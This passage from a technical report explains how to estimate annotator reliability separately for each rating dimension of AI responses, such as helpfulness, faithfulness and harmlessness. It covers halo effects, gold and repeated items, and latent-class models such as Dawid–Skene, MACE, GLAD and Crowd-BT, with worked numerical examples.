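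The first correction replaces $t_i + b_j$ with an impression $\mu_{ij}$, which all of a worker's ratings of a text share. The impression is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $t_i + b_j$ and variance 1. Five high ratings of a text from one worker then count as one good impression with small deviations, rather than as five separate votes, as in the base model. The second correction drops the superscript $m$ from the noise terms, so each worker and each text has the same noise on every criterion.

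To test the models, the researchers took five to ten workers who had rated everything together and estimated the quality of the texts from their ratings. They treated the average of the 100 separate ratings as the truth. These are the rank correlations with that truth, averaged over the six panel sizes:

| Model | Reviews, general quality | Reviews, five criteria | Profiles, general quality | Profiles, five criteria |
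|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Shared noise | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Impression | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The impression term helped a lot on reviews and made little difference on profiles. Using both corrections gave the best estimates of general quality, but the impression term alone did better for individual criteria. The results are noisy. The base model's correlation for the general quality of reviews was 0.64 with seven workers and 0.31 with ten, although adding workers should raise it.

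The shared-noise correction assumes that a worker is equally reliable on every criterion. Adding it to the impression term made the criterion estimates worse in both datasets, which mildly supports modeling a separate reliability for each criterion. The support is only mild because the correction also assumes that each text is equally hard to rate on every criterion, and that assumption could have made the estimates worse instead.

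### Halo in ratings of AI responses

Dimensions can correlate highly without halo, since a good response is often good in several ways. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading, therefore measures halo as the correlation that remains after a model accounts for essay quality. Even this figure depends on the analysis. For the same trained human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another that also included language models.

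Participants in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, said how important attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in AI responses. They then talked to several models, rated the responses, and scored their favorite response on seven attributes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) averaged those scores for each of 21 models. Across the models, the averages for pairs of attributes correlated at 0.92 on average, so a single common factor could account for about 93 percent of the variation in the seven attributes.

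Chen and colleagues removed this common perceived quality and checked whether anything useful was left. Participants who cared more about an attribute tended to give higher ratings to models that other people perceived as strong on it. The coefficient for this effect was 0.93 with the full profiles and 0.29 (standard error 0.08) with the common part removed. Matching each priority with the wrong attribute gave an average coefficient of −0.06. The seven ratings therefore contain separate information, though much less than seven columns would suggest. It is unclear how much of the common part is halo, because some models really are better at nearly everything and participants described only responses they had already picked.

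MultiPref has a similar ambiguity. Its annotators compare responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then give an overall preference. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted overall preferences with the rule that a response wins if it is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. The rule contradicted an annotator's overall choice in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons when applied to that annotator's own dimension labels, and in 28.8 percent when applied to the average labels of the other annotators. Annotators would produce this pattern if they picked a favorite and then marked it ahead on every dimension, but also if they were careful, disagreed about the responses, and based their overall choices on their own dimension labels.

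Research on language assessment points slightly more clearly to a halo effect. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a rater's overall scores for learners' writing correlated at 0.75 to 0.76 with reference scores for three aspects of the writing. The rater's scores for each aspect correlated less strongly with those reference scores, at 0.70 to 0.74.

By contrast, Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, found that human annotators agreed about as well on texts whose quality varied between dimensions as on texts of even quality. If halo affected some annotators more than others, agreement should be lower on the uneven texts. But this test would miss a halo that all annotators share, such as a common bias toward fluent prose.

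### Splitting the task

Crowdworkers for BeaverTails, a safety dataset from the same group as Safe RLHF, at first judged whether a response was safe and ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness in a single stage. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) abandoned this method after two weeks. Researchers and annotators disagreed about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, especially about whether a false answer is harmful and how a model should discuss topics such as gun control. Much of the ranking data was unusable because the safety labels it relied on were wrong.

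In the new procedure, annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses in a second stage. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15 percent. Clearer definitions probably explain most of the increase, since the change replaced one vague question with 14 narrower ones. Some halo effect remained in the second stage, because annotators saw the safety labels and still produced both rankings together.

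Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, ran a small experiment on the order of questions. Three annotators gave direct preferences on one group of creative-writing pairs. On another group, they first gave scores on five points, such as readability and logic, and then gave a preference. Agreement was higher on each point than on the direct preferences, and scoring the points first also raised agreement on the final preference. The two groups totaled only 200 pairs, and higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. Still, scoring the points first is an easy improvement for projects that need an overall preference anyway.

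Separate tasks cost more than a combined one. Ito and Kashima paid 10 cents for five separate ratings of a text and 5 cents for all five together. A reasonable compromise is to collect most labels together but have every annotator judge a random subset one dimension at a time. Comparing the two sets shows how much the combined task changes each person's labels. Separate requests are easy to arrange when the annotators are language models, and in Sunkavalli's test they reduced the typical halo correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

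### Choices or ratings

Pairwise choices remove differences in strictness, because a harsh annotator and a lenient one can pick the same winner. They also fit the Bradley–Terry model directly. But the winner may still be unacceptable. If both responses contain an invented fact, a choice between them doesn't record it.

Ratings and yes-or-no labels record how each response does on its own, which choices between responses don't. Researchers can also turn ratings into choices later, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does with helpfulness scores, but they can't turn choices back into ratings. Yes-or-no labels suit faithfulness and harmlessness, where guidelines can define a violation, while choices suit helpfulness, which people find easier to compare than to score. Using both formats makes raw accuracies hard to compare between dimensions, but researchers can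 still compare annotators on the same dimension.

### Overlap and assignment

Two labels on an item can show that annotators disagree, but not who is wrong. If three or more annotators make mistakes independently, a model such as Dawid–Skene can estimate each annotator's accuracy without gold items. Not every item needs that many labels, so a project can collect one label each for most items and four or five each for a shared subset. The number needed for a stable estimate depends on how similar the dimensions are.

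The project should also keep the labels that look wrong. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), like HelpSteer2, kept only the three annotations per sample that agreed most and dropped samples where even those differed widely. This may improve the training data, but it removes the evidence that would identify an unreliable annotator.

Random assignment stops one annotator from getting all the hard items. Items labeled by more than one annotator must also link the whole annotator pool. If one team labels medical questions and another labels legal ones, no statistical model can distinguish a weak team from a hard subject unless some items go to both teams. Each annotator should also label every dimension, preferably judging different responses on each.

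Each worker's reliability is harder to measure in a large crowd because each person tends to label fewer examples. HelpSteer2's workers labeled only about 75 examples each on average, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). Even if all 75 were gold items, a worker's measured accuracy of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

### Gold items for each dimension

Each gold item needs a correct label on the dimension it tests, and projects have to make these items differently for each dimension. For faithfulness, a researcher can change a date or a name in an accurate summary. For harmlessness, the correct label depends on the written guidelines. Ji and colleagues told annotators that a false account of an election was safe, because it didn't involve personal safety, law or morality, but that bad advice about eating salt was unsafe. Another project might label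 the election account unsafe, so harmlessness gold items rarely transfer between projects. For helpfulness, requests with checkable conditions, such as a word limit, avoid most disputes between experts but test only the easy part of judging helpfulness.

Gold items should also include summaries that are good on one dimension and bad on another. If all the faithful summaries are fluent and all the unfaithful ones are clumsy, an annotator who mistakes fluency for faithfulness gets a perfect score. The same annotator would score 50 percent on a set of forty summaries with ten for each combination of fluent or clumsy and faithful or unfaithful. The two summaries of the encyclopedia entry on the solar system would fit well in such a set, since the crisp one is unfaithful and the clumsy one is faithful.

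Pairs that are close calls make poor gold questions for measuring an annotator's reliability. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a fraction $\eta$ of pairs carefully and chooses at random with equal probability on the rest. The chance of agreeing with an expert is then $(1+\bar c\,\eta)/2$, where $\bar c$ is the average over pairs of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, and $p$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert prefer the first response. If both probabilities are 0.6, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 52.0 percent of the time and one who is careful on 80 percent of pairs agrees 51.6 percent of the time, a difference that is almost impossible to detect. If both are 0.95, the figures are 90.5 and 82.4 percent.

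Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked pairs per annotator to separate careful from careless work. Checking three dimensions could triple that number. Gold items with obvious answers reduce it but mostly measure attention, so a good set also includes some hard items whose answers experts have taken the time to work out from sources.

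### Repeated items and "cannot tell"

Liu and colleagues propose giving annotators some items twice. In their model, an annotator's two labels match with probability $\tfrac12 + \eta(1-\delta)/2$, where $\eta$ is the share of pairs the annotator labels carefully and $\delta$ reflects how often a careful annotator wavers. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the labels match 95 percent of the time for an annotator who is always careful and 86 percent for one who is careful on 80 percent of pairs. The method is attractive for helpfulness because nobody has to know the right answer.

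The calculation assumes that careful people are equally consistent on easy and hard items, which seems unlikely. A more basic limit is that consistent annotators can still be wrong. An annotator who always prefers the longer response will pass, as will one who always checks summaries against their own knowledge instead of the source. Repeats and gold items therefore work best together. Someone who fails both may be careless, while someone who fails only the gold items probably needs clearer instructions or more knowledge. Swapping the order of the responses on repeats also catches people who always pick the first one.

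A "cannot tell" button keeps guesses out of the data. Suppose an annotator knows the answer to 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions about faithfulness and guesses the other 30. Without the button, they get about 85 right, and nobody can tell which answers were guesses. With it, they can mark those 30 "cannot tell" and get 70 out of 70. The project should report how often each person uses the button alongside their accuracy, because annotators could otherwise look more reliable by skipping hard items.

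Annotators need separate buttons for "cannot tell", "equally good" and "does not apply" because these answers mean different things. In PRISM's open-ended conversations, participants chose "N/A" for up to 21 percent of ratings on an attribute, most often when rating whether a response reflected their values. Forcing them to answer would have added a lot of noise to that dimension and little to the others.

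### Annotator identities and public datasets

Every label should carry the guideline version, the order of the responses, and a pseudonymous code that stays the same for each annotator across all dimensions. Response time is worth recording separately for each question. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found response times in MultiPref useless as a sign of preference strength, possibly because annotators answered several other questions in the same task.

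MultiPref is nevertheless the best public starting point. Kaufmann and colleagues report that it has 5,323 prompts, 10,461 distinct responses and 227 identified annotators, while *Diverging Preferences* gives an earlier count of 189 annotators. Each comparison has four labels, two from experts and two from regular workers. *RE-PO* (2025) used the annotator identities to estimate one reliability per annotator. It found that most were reliable, but it gave less weight to the labels of a sizable minority. The natural next step is to estimate a separate reliability for each dimension, but annotators judged the dimensions together in the same task, so a halo effect may make those estimates look too similar.

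| Dataset | Annotator identities | Overlapping labels | Separate dimensions | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Yes, 227 people | Four per pair | Helpful, truthful, harmless, plus overall | Reliability by annotator and dimension |
| PRISM | Yes | None, one participant per conversation | Seven attributes, for the preferred response only | Differences in what people value |
| HelpSteer2 | No | At least three per response | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Agreement by dimension |
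| HelpSteer3-Preference | None documented | Three kept per pair | No, one preference | Agreement on overall preference |
| BeaverTails (330k version) | None documented | 3.34 per response on average | Safety label, helpfulness and harmlessness rankings | Agreement by dimension |

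## Estimating reliability on one dimension with a latent-class model

Gold items are expensive, so most projects have far more unchecked labels than checked ones. A latent-class model estimates each annotator's reliability from the unchecked labels. It treats each item's correct label as an unobserved class and infers both the classes and the annotators' error rates from how the labels agree and disagree.

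Grading the annotators requires the correct labels, but finding those labels requires knowing which annotators to trust. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this by alternating between estimating the labels and estimating the annotators' reliability. They developed the method for medical records, where nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their model is still the usual starting point, and it can be fitted separately to the harmlessness labels and the faithfulness labels to estimate reliability on each dimension.

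### The Dawid–Skene model

Each item $i$ has a true class $z_i$, such as harmful or safe, and a fraction $\pi_k$ of all items belong to class $k$. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix whose entry $\theta_{jkl}$ is the probability that they give label $l$ to an item whose true class is $k$. With two classes, the annotator's sensitivity (the share of harmful items they label harmful) and specificity (the share of safe items they label safe) determine the whole matrix.

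The model also assumes conditional independence. Among items of the same true class, one annotator's mistake on an item makes another annotator's mistake on it neither more nor less likely. The probability of all the labels, called the likelihood, is then:

$$P(y \mid \theta, \pi) = \prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{jk\,y_{ij}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave item $i$. The sum is over all classes the item could belong to, and the inner product is over only the annotators who labeled that item. Fitting the model means finding the class frequencies and confusion matrices that maximize this probability.

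Dawid and Skene did this with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which repeats two steps. The expectation step, or E-step, keeps the frequencies and matrices fixed and uses Bayes' rule to calculate $q_{ik}$, the probability that item $i$ belongs to class $k$:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{jm\,y_{ij}}}$$

The maximization step, or M-step, keeps these probabilities fixed and re-estimates everything else:

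$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i q_{ik} \qquad\qquad \theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} q_{ik}}{\sum_{i} q_{ik}}$$

$I$ is the number of items, and both sums in the second formula cover only items that annotator $j$ labeled. The second formula is the proportion of this annotator's class-$k$ items that they labeled $l$. Because the classes are uncertain, an item with a 0.7 probability of being harmful counts as 0.7 of a harmful item and 0.3 of a safe one.

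A common way to start is to set $q_{ik}$ to the share of the item's annotators who chose class $k$. The likelihood never falls between rounds, so the estimates converge, although they may converge to a local maximum. Running the algorithm from several starting points reduces that risk. Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure", though it is no longer slow on modern computers.

### A harmlessness example

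Suppose one response in ten is harmful. Annotator 1 flags reluctantly, catching 60 percent of harmful responses and passing 98 percent of safe ones. Annotators 2 and 3 flag readily, each catching 90 percent of harmful responses and passing 80 percent of safe ones.

Annotators 2 and 3 call a response harmful, and annotator 1 calls it safe. The probability that a response is harmful and receives these labels is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0324. The probability that it is safe and receives them is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0353. Given these labels, the probability that the response is harmful is therefore 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0353), or 0.48. A majority vote would call the response harmful, although it is slightly more likely to be safe.

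The table applies the same calculation to an invented batch of 1,000 responses:

| Who says "harmful" | Probability of harm | Responses | Expected number harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three | 0.985 | 60 | 59.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.48 | 100 | 47.9 |
| 1 and one other | 0.65 | 20 | 13.0 |
| Only 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Only 2 or only 3 | 0.025 | 250 | 6.2 |
| Nobody | 0.0007 | 550 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 127.6 |

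Two flags are stronger evidence of harm when one comes from annotator 1, who rarely flags a safe response. But a flag from annotator 1 alone is weak evidence, because the other two would probably have flagged a harmful response too.

These probabilities are the result of the E-step. The M-step uses them to update annotator 1's confusion matrix. Annotator 1 flagged 100 responses in total, of which the model expects 59.1 + 13.0 + 1.0 = 73.1 to be harmful. There are 127.6 harmful responses in expectation, so the new estimate is that annotator 1 catches 73.1 / 127.6, or 57 percent. The other 26.9 flags fell on 872.4 safe responses, a false-alarm rate of 3 percent:

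| True class | Annotator 1 says "harmful" | Annotator 1 says "safe" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Safe | 0.03 | 0.97 |

If the majority vote were taken as the truth, annotator 1 would appear to catch only 80 of 180 harmful responses, or 44 percent. This method counts every response flagged by only annotators 2 and 3 as a miss for annotator 1, while the latent-class model counts each as slightly less than half a miss.

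After the M-step updates all three matrices and the class frequency, the next E-step raises the probability of harm for those disputed responses from 0.48 to 0.56. The starting values predicted about 68 such responses per 1,000 and the batch contained 100, so the model revises its estimate of how common harm is. The majority label for these responses has gone from probably wrong to probably right in one round, so keeping the probability would be safer than rounding it to a yes or no.

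### Missed harm and false alarms

A single accuracy figure poorly summarizes how reliably an annotator judges harmlessness. Annotator 1 is right on 94 percent of responses and annotator 2 on 81 percent. But nine in ten responses are safe, so an annotator who passes everything without reading it is right on 90 percent, well above annotator 2.

Per 1,000 responses, annotator 1 misses 40 harmful ones and raises 18 false alarms, while annotator 2 misses 10 and raises 180. If missing a harmful response is more than 5.4 times as bad as raising a false alarm, annotator 2 is the better choice for a project that relies on only one of them. A miss is probably that much worse when screening for instructions to make a nerve agent, but probably not when deciding whether a joke is too rude. A project needs both rows of the matrix to make this comparison.

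The probability above which a response should count as harmful also depends on how bad a missed harm is relative to a false alarm. If it is $c$ times as bad, it makes sense to set the threshold at $1/(1+c)$. With $c = 10$ the threshold is 0.09, so the disputed response at 0.48 counts as harmful and the one that only annotator 1 flagged, at 0.05, counts as safe.

### Enough annotators, and better than chance

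Two annotators are not enough to fit the model. In the pair who each flagged 8 of 200 responses, with only two flagged by both, either annotator could be perfect while the other catches a quarter of harmful responses and raises false alarms on 3 percent of safe ones. Both explanations fit the data exactly, as do many in between.

Estimating a two-class model takes at least three annotators. Two annotators can produce four combinations of labels, which give three independent frequencies because the four must sum to one. The model has five unknowns: the frequency of one class and two error rates for each annotator. Three annotators give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate the model but leaves none for checking its assumptions. Four annotators give 15 for nine unknowns, so checking whether the model fits requires at least four people to label some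 of the same items.

Even with many annotators, the labels alone don't determine which class is which. In the harmlessness example, the labels would be exactly the same if 90 percent of responses were harmful and annotator 1 flagged 2 percent of the harmful ones and 60 percent of the safe ones. Something other than the labels has to rule this out, usually the assumption that annotators do better than chance. An annotator who catches only 40 percent of harmful responses meets this modest requirement if they flag fewer than 40 percent of safe ones.

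Software packages differ in how they build in the assumption that annotators do better than chance. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, exclude any solution in which an annotator does worse than chance. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe a softer method. Their R package, rater, uses a prior for each true class that carries the weight of roughly eight earlier labels, 60 percent of them correct. If an annotator misreads the scale and labels everything backwards, reversing the labels would make them useful, but a model with the strict rule can only treat that annotator as a guesser.

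The classes may also capture something other than the intended dimension. The model finds whatever hidden division best explains which labels occur together, and it has no information about what "harmful" means. If annotators respond to swearing more consistently than to danger, the class it finds may be closer to "contains swearing". The best protection is to include gold items, whose answers are already known. A project can fix their class probabilities at those answers in the E-step, which also prevents the classes from swapping.

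### Sparse annotators and rare classes

In a large crowd, each annotator's confusion matrix may be estimated from very few items. HelpSteer2's workers labeled about 75 examples each. If one response in ten were harmful, each worker would see only seven or eight harmful ones. For an annotator who actually catches 60 percent of harmful responses, the estimate of that rate would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points even if the true classes were known, and a wider one when the classes are also estimated.

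Small counts also lead to false certainty. Pullin and colleagues warn that the EM algorithm often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Suppose annotator 1 raises no false alarms in a small batch, and the model sets their false-alarm rate to zero. The model then assigns a probability of 1 that any response annotator 1 flags is harmful, no matter how many others pass it. In the example above, the correct probability when only annotator 1 flags a response is 0.05.

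A prior prevents this by adding a few imaginary labels to the real ones. With rater's default prior, an annotator who caught eight out of eight known harmful responses would get an estimate of 80 percent instead of 100. A hierarchical prior also uses the other annotators to estimate what a typical matrix looks like.

Another remedy is to include more responses that are probably harmful among the items that several people label. This gives better estimates of how often each annotator misses harm, as long as the added responses aren't unusually blatant. The project must restore the ordinary class frequency before applying the matrices to ordinary data. If it left the frequency at one half, the probability of harm for the disputed response would be 0.89 instead of 0.48.

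### Shared errors

Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and the failure is hard to notice because it makes the results look better. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 sit together and always give the same label, while each still catches 90 percent of harmful responses and passes 80 percent of safe ones. Their two flags then provide only as much evidence as one. If they flag a response and annotator 1 does not, the correct probability of harm is 0.17, but the model calculates 0.48. If five such annotators always made the same mistakes and all flagged a response, the model would put the probability of harm at 0.995 instead of the correct 0.33.

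Refitting the matrices makes the estimates worse. For the three annotators, the model can now fit the labels perfectly with error rates of zero for annotators 2 and 3. In that fit, 27 percent of responses are harmful and annotator 1 catches only 21 percent of them. In reality, 10 percent are harmful, and two thirds of annotator 2's flags are false alarms. Collecting more items would not help, because the wrong solution would still fit the labels.

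This can happen even when annotators work separately. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a confident tone seems to have misled the whole crowd. A latent-class model fitted to that crowd's labels would probably have estimated that the annotators were reliable and made few errors.

Han and colleagues found that real labels depart from the Dawid–Skene model in this direction. They fitted it to dentists' judgments of X-rays and to crowdworkers' judgments of whether one sentence implies another. In both cases the model predicted more items with mixed votes than there were, so annotators agreed more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Projects can run the same check by simulating labels from the fitted model and comparing the number of unanimous items with the real number. But the extra agreement may also arise because some items are so easy that everyone gets them right,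 and only gold items can show whether the unanimous answers are correct.

### MACE

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) uses a simpler model of how annotators make mistakes. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it for crowds in which some workers click through tasks for the money. On each item, annotator $j$ either tries, with probability $t_j$, and gives the correct label, or guesses according to a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. The researchers acknowledge that people who try are sometimes wrong, but they assume otherwise to keep the number of unknowns small.

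With two classes, MACE can reproduce any better-than-chance confusion matrix. An annotator's trust score is the share of harmful responses they flag minus the share of safe ones they flag. That gives 0.58 for annotator 1 and 0.70 for annotators 2 and 3, the reverse of their order by accuracy. You can't tell from the score whether someone was lazy, because annotator 1 may have read every word and still missed the subtle harms. With three or more classes, MACE uses fewer parameters than a full confusion matrix, but it can't represent an annotator who confuses two particular classes.

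MACE assumes all classes are equally common, which is a more serious problem for harmlessness. With the same error rates as before, it would put the disputed response at 0.89 instead of 0.48, and a response that only annotator 1 flagged at 0.32 instead of 0.05. MACE is a better choice for classes of similar size and for crowds with many workers, few labels each, and much spam.

The method works well in those conditions. Hovy and colleagues compared its trust scores with workers' true accuracy on three language tasks. The correlations were 0.90 or 0.91 with the best version of the method, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for each worker's raw agreement with others. The effect on the final labels was smaller. On entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 90 percent with majority voting to 93 percent. On a task where nearly everyone was right, it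 stayed at 99 percent. Estimating reliability is most useful for deciding whom to rehire or retrain, and may do less to improve labels that already have ten votes each.

### Items that differ in difficulty

The Dawid–Skene model gives an annotator the same chance of error on every item in a class. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, point out that this is often untrue, because people mislabel hard items more than easy ones. A wrong date in the first line of a summary is easier to catch than a change from "may cause" to "causes". If an annotator happened to receive mostly subtle cases, the model would attribute the extra errors to the annotator rather than to the difficulty of the items.

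GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed for labeling images, adds a number for each item:

$$P(\text{annotator } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j b_i}}$$

Here $a_j$ is the annotator's ability and $b_i$, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. As an item gets harder, everyone's chance of being right moves towards one half. An annotator with negative ability is usually wrong, and the model reverses their labels.

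In a simulation with 50 annotators and a mixture of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5 percent of labels wrong, the Dawid–Skene method 8.4 percent, and majority voting 11.2 percent. The bad annotators must have outnumbered the good ones, because majority voting would almost never be wrong at the 25-to-1 ratio of good to bad that Whitehill and colleagues report. The result therefore applies to an extreme case, a crowd with a couple of experts among near-guessers. When the task was to spot genuine enjoyment in real photographs of smiles, GLAD matched experts on 78 percent of images and majority voting matched them on 72 percent.

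GLAD has two weaknesses for alignment labels. It gives each annotator a single ability parameter, so it can't distinguish annotator 1's missed harms from annotator 2's false alarms. It also assumes that competent people guess on hard items, but a confidently worded falsehood leads most of them to the same wrong answer.

Han and colleagues' model deals with the first problem by combining item difficulty with separate rates for missed cases and false alarms. Their best version also lets items differ in how sharply they separate good annotators from bad ones. It predicted held-out ratings better than the Dawid–Skene model on both the X-rays and the sentence pairs. Versions with a single ability per annotator did worse than those with two rates, which supports using the whole matrix. But the comparison did not use correct labels, so it doesn't show how well the model finds the truth, since a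 model that captured a shared mistake would also predict ratings well.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, November 2026) provides a more direct test. It compares item response models, which come from the theory of exams and treat annotators as test takers, with majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and GLAD on six datasets that have expert labels. The item response models gave the most stable results. They had the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, on four of the six datasets, but by small margins. On photographs of animals that are easily mistaken for one another, the versions with a confusion matrix did better than those without, and plain Dawid–Skene also did well.

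Wullschleger and colleagues recovered annotators' abilities reliably on five of the six datasets; the sixth had only three labels per image. They recovered item difficulty less precisely and less consistently, especially with the more complex models on a dataset with about 51 labels per image. None of the datasets contains judgments of AI responses. The entailment data is the closest, because checking a summary for faithfulness also requires judging whether one text supports another.

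For harmlessness or faithfulness labels, a Dawid–Skene model with priors is a sensible default. Adding item difficulty is worthwhile when the check for unanimous items shows a poor fit and most items have five or more labels. With fewer labels, the small gains on these benchmarks don't justify an extra unknown for every item.

### Pairwise choices

When annotators choose the better of two responses in random order, neither answer is rare. Mistaking the first response for the better one costs the same as the opposite mistake. One reliability figure per annotator is then enough, unless someone favors a position on the screen. Crowd-BT, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adds such a figure to the Bradley–Terry model:

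$$P(j \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \rho_j\,\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} + (1-\rho_j)\,\frac{e^{s_B}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the responses' scores and $\rho_j$ is the annotator's reliability. When $\rho_j$ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When it is 0.5, the annotator chooses at random and their choices have no effect on the scores. When it is 0, the annotator always reverses the preference, and the model counts each choice as a preference for the other response. If the two scores are equal, every annotator chooses each response with probability one half.

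Crowd-BT works best when many comparisons link the same items, as in ranking search results. If one group of items always beats another, the gap between their estimated scores can grow without limit. Chen, Bennett and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary item that ties with every other item. The problem is severe in preference data for language models, because responses to one prompt are rarely compared with responses to another. MultiPref has about two responses per prompt and four labels per pair, so each score difference would be estimated from only four labels. Replacing these separately estimated scores with a reward model's scores avoids the problem, since a reward model learns from all the prompts at once. However, an annotator who notices errors that the reward model can't detect will then seem unreliable.

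The starting values matter too, because the fitting procedure can get stuck on a poor solution. Chen, Bennett and colleagues suggest starting every annotator's reliability at 1 when most annotators are good, and otherwise starting it at the annotator's score on a few gold items.

### Users who never label the same item

Chatbot users sometimes see two answers to their own question and click the one they prefer. No two users judge the same pair, so none of the models above can compare them. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If $\mu$ is the share of cases in which a careful judge prefers the stronger model's answer, and $\eta_j$ is user $j$'s attentiveness from 0 to 1, then:

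$$P(\text{user } j \text{ picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

A user who clicks at random picks the stronger model half the time, and an attentive one does so more often. But clicks alone aren't enough to estimate both $\eta_j$, the probability that user $j$ is attentive, and $\mu$, the probability that an attentive user picks the stronger model. A user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu$ at 0.6, or attentive one time in five with $\mu$ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for all users, and suggest having experts label a few tens of pairs to estimate it.

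The estimates are more precise when the gap between the models is larger. With 50 clicks from a fully attentive user, the margin of error on $\eta_j$ is about 0.08 when $\mu$ is 0.98, but about 0.5 when $\mu$ is 0.74. Very unequal pairs make careless users easier to identify, but the language model may learn little from them because the worse answer is so obviously bad.

Cai and Li tested the method by training a language model on the choices of 400 simulated users. Keeping only the most attentive 80 percent raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63 to 67 percent in one setting and from 58 to 64 percent in another. When both answers came from the same model, filtering did not change the win rate. A reward model supplied the attentive choices and random draws supplied the careless ones, so the simulated users behaved much as the method assumes.

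The assumption could fail if real users have different tastes. Someone who reads every word but prefers the weaker model's answers because they are shorter would look careless. The method also gives each user only one figure, for their overall choices. To estimate how attentive users are to faithfulness, a project would have to ask them which answer is more faithful to its source, and use two models with a known difference in faithfulness.

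## Deciding how much the dimensions should share

A project with labels on both helpfulness and faithfulness can fit one latent-class model to all of them and get a single reliability for each annotator, or fit a model to each dimension and get two. Separate reliabilities reveal any interaction between annotator and dimension, which a single reliability hides. But each is estimated from fewer labels, and the model ignores an annotator's record on helpfulness when it assesses their faithfulness labels. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates a reliability for each dimension but pulls it towards the level estimated from the annotator's other labels, more strongly when the annotator has few labels on that dimension.

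### What averaging costs

Suppose three annotators choose the better of two responses, their mistakes are independent, and their true accuracies are:

| | Helpfulness | Faithfulness | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotator A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Annotator B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Annotator C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

A finds the first response more helpful, while B and C prefer the second. The chance that A is right and the other two are wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. The chance that A is wrong and the other two are right is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. Given these votes, the probability that A is right is 0.108 / (0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72. The same calculation with the averaged accuracies gives 0.30, so the project would record the wrong winner in most such cases.

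With separate accuracies, each annotator's vote is weighted by the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right. On helpfulness, the weights are 2.20 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.41 for C. A outweighs the other two together, so the best rule is to copy A on helpfulness and, by the same reasoning, C on faithfulness, which is right 90 percent of the time. If each annotator's accuracy is instead averaged across the two dimensions, the weights become 1.10, 0.85 and 1.10. Any two annotators then outvote the third, so the rule is the same as majority vote, which is right 83.4 percent of the time on either dimension.

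These accuracies are extreme, and with milder ones the problem may not arise. Suppose the three annotators were right 80, 75 and 70 percent of the time on helpfulness, and 70, 75 and 80 percent on faithfulness. Any two would then outvote the third, so separate and averaged reliabilities would produce the same winner on every item. Only the probabilities would differ. If A disagreed with the other two on helpfulness, A would be right with probability 0.36 by the separate figures and 0.25 by the averaged ones. A project that collects three labels per item and keeps only the winner would gain nothing from estimating reliability separately for each dimension.

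### Partial pooling

One formula covers all three choices:

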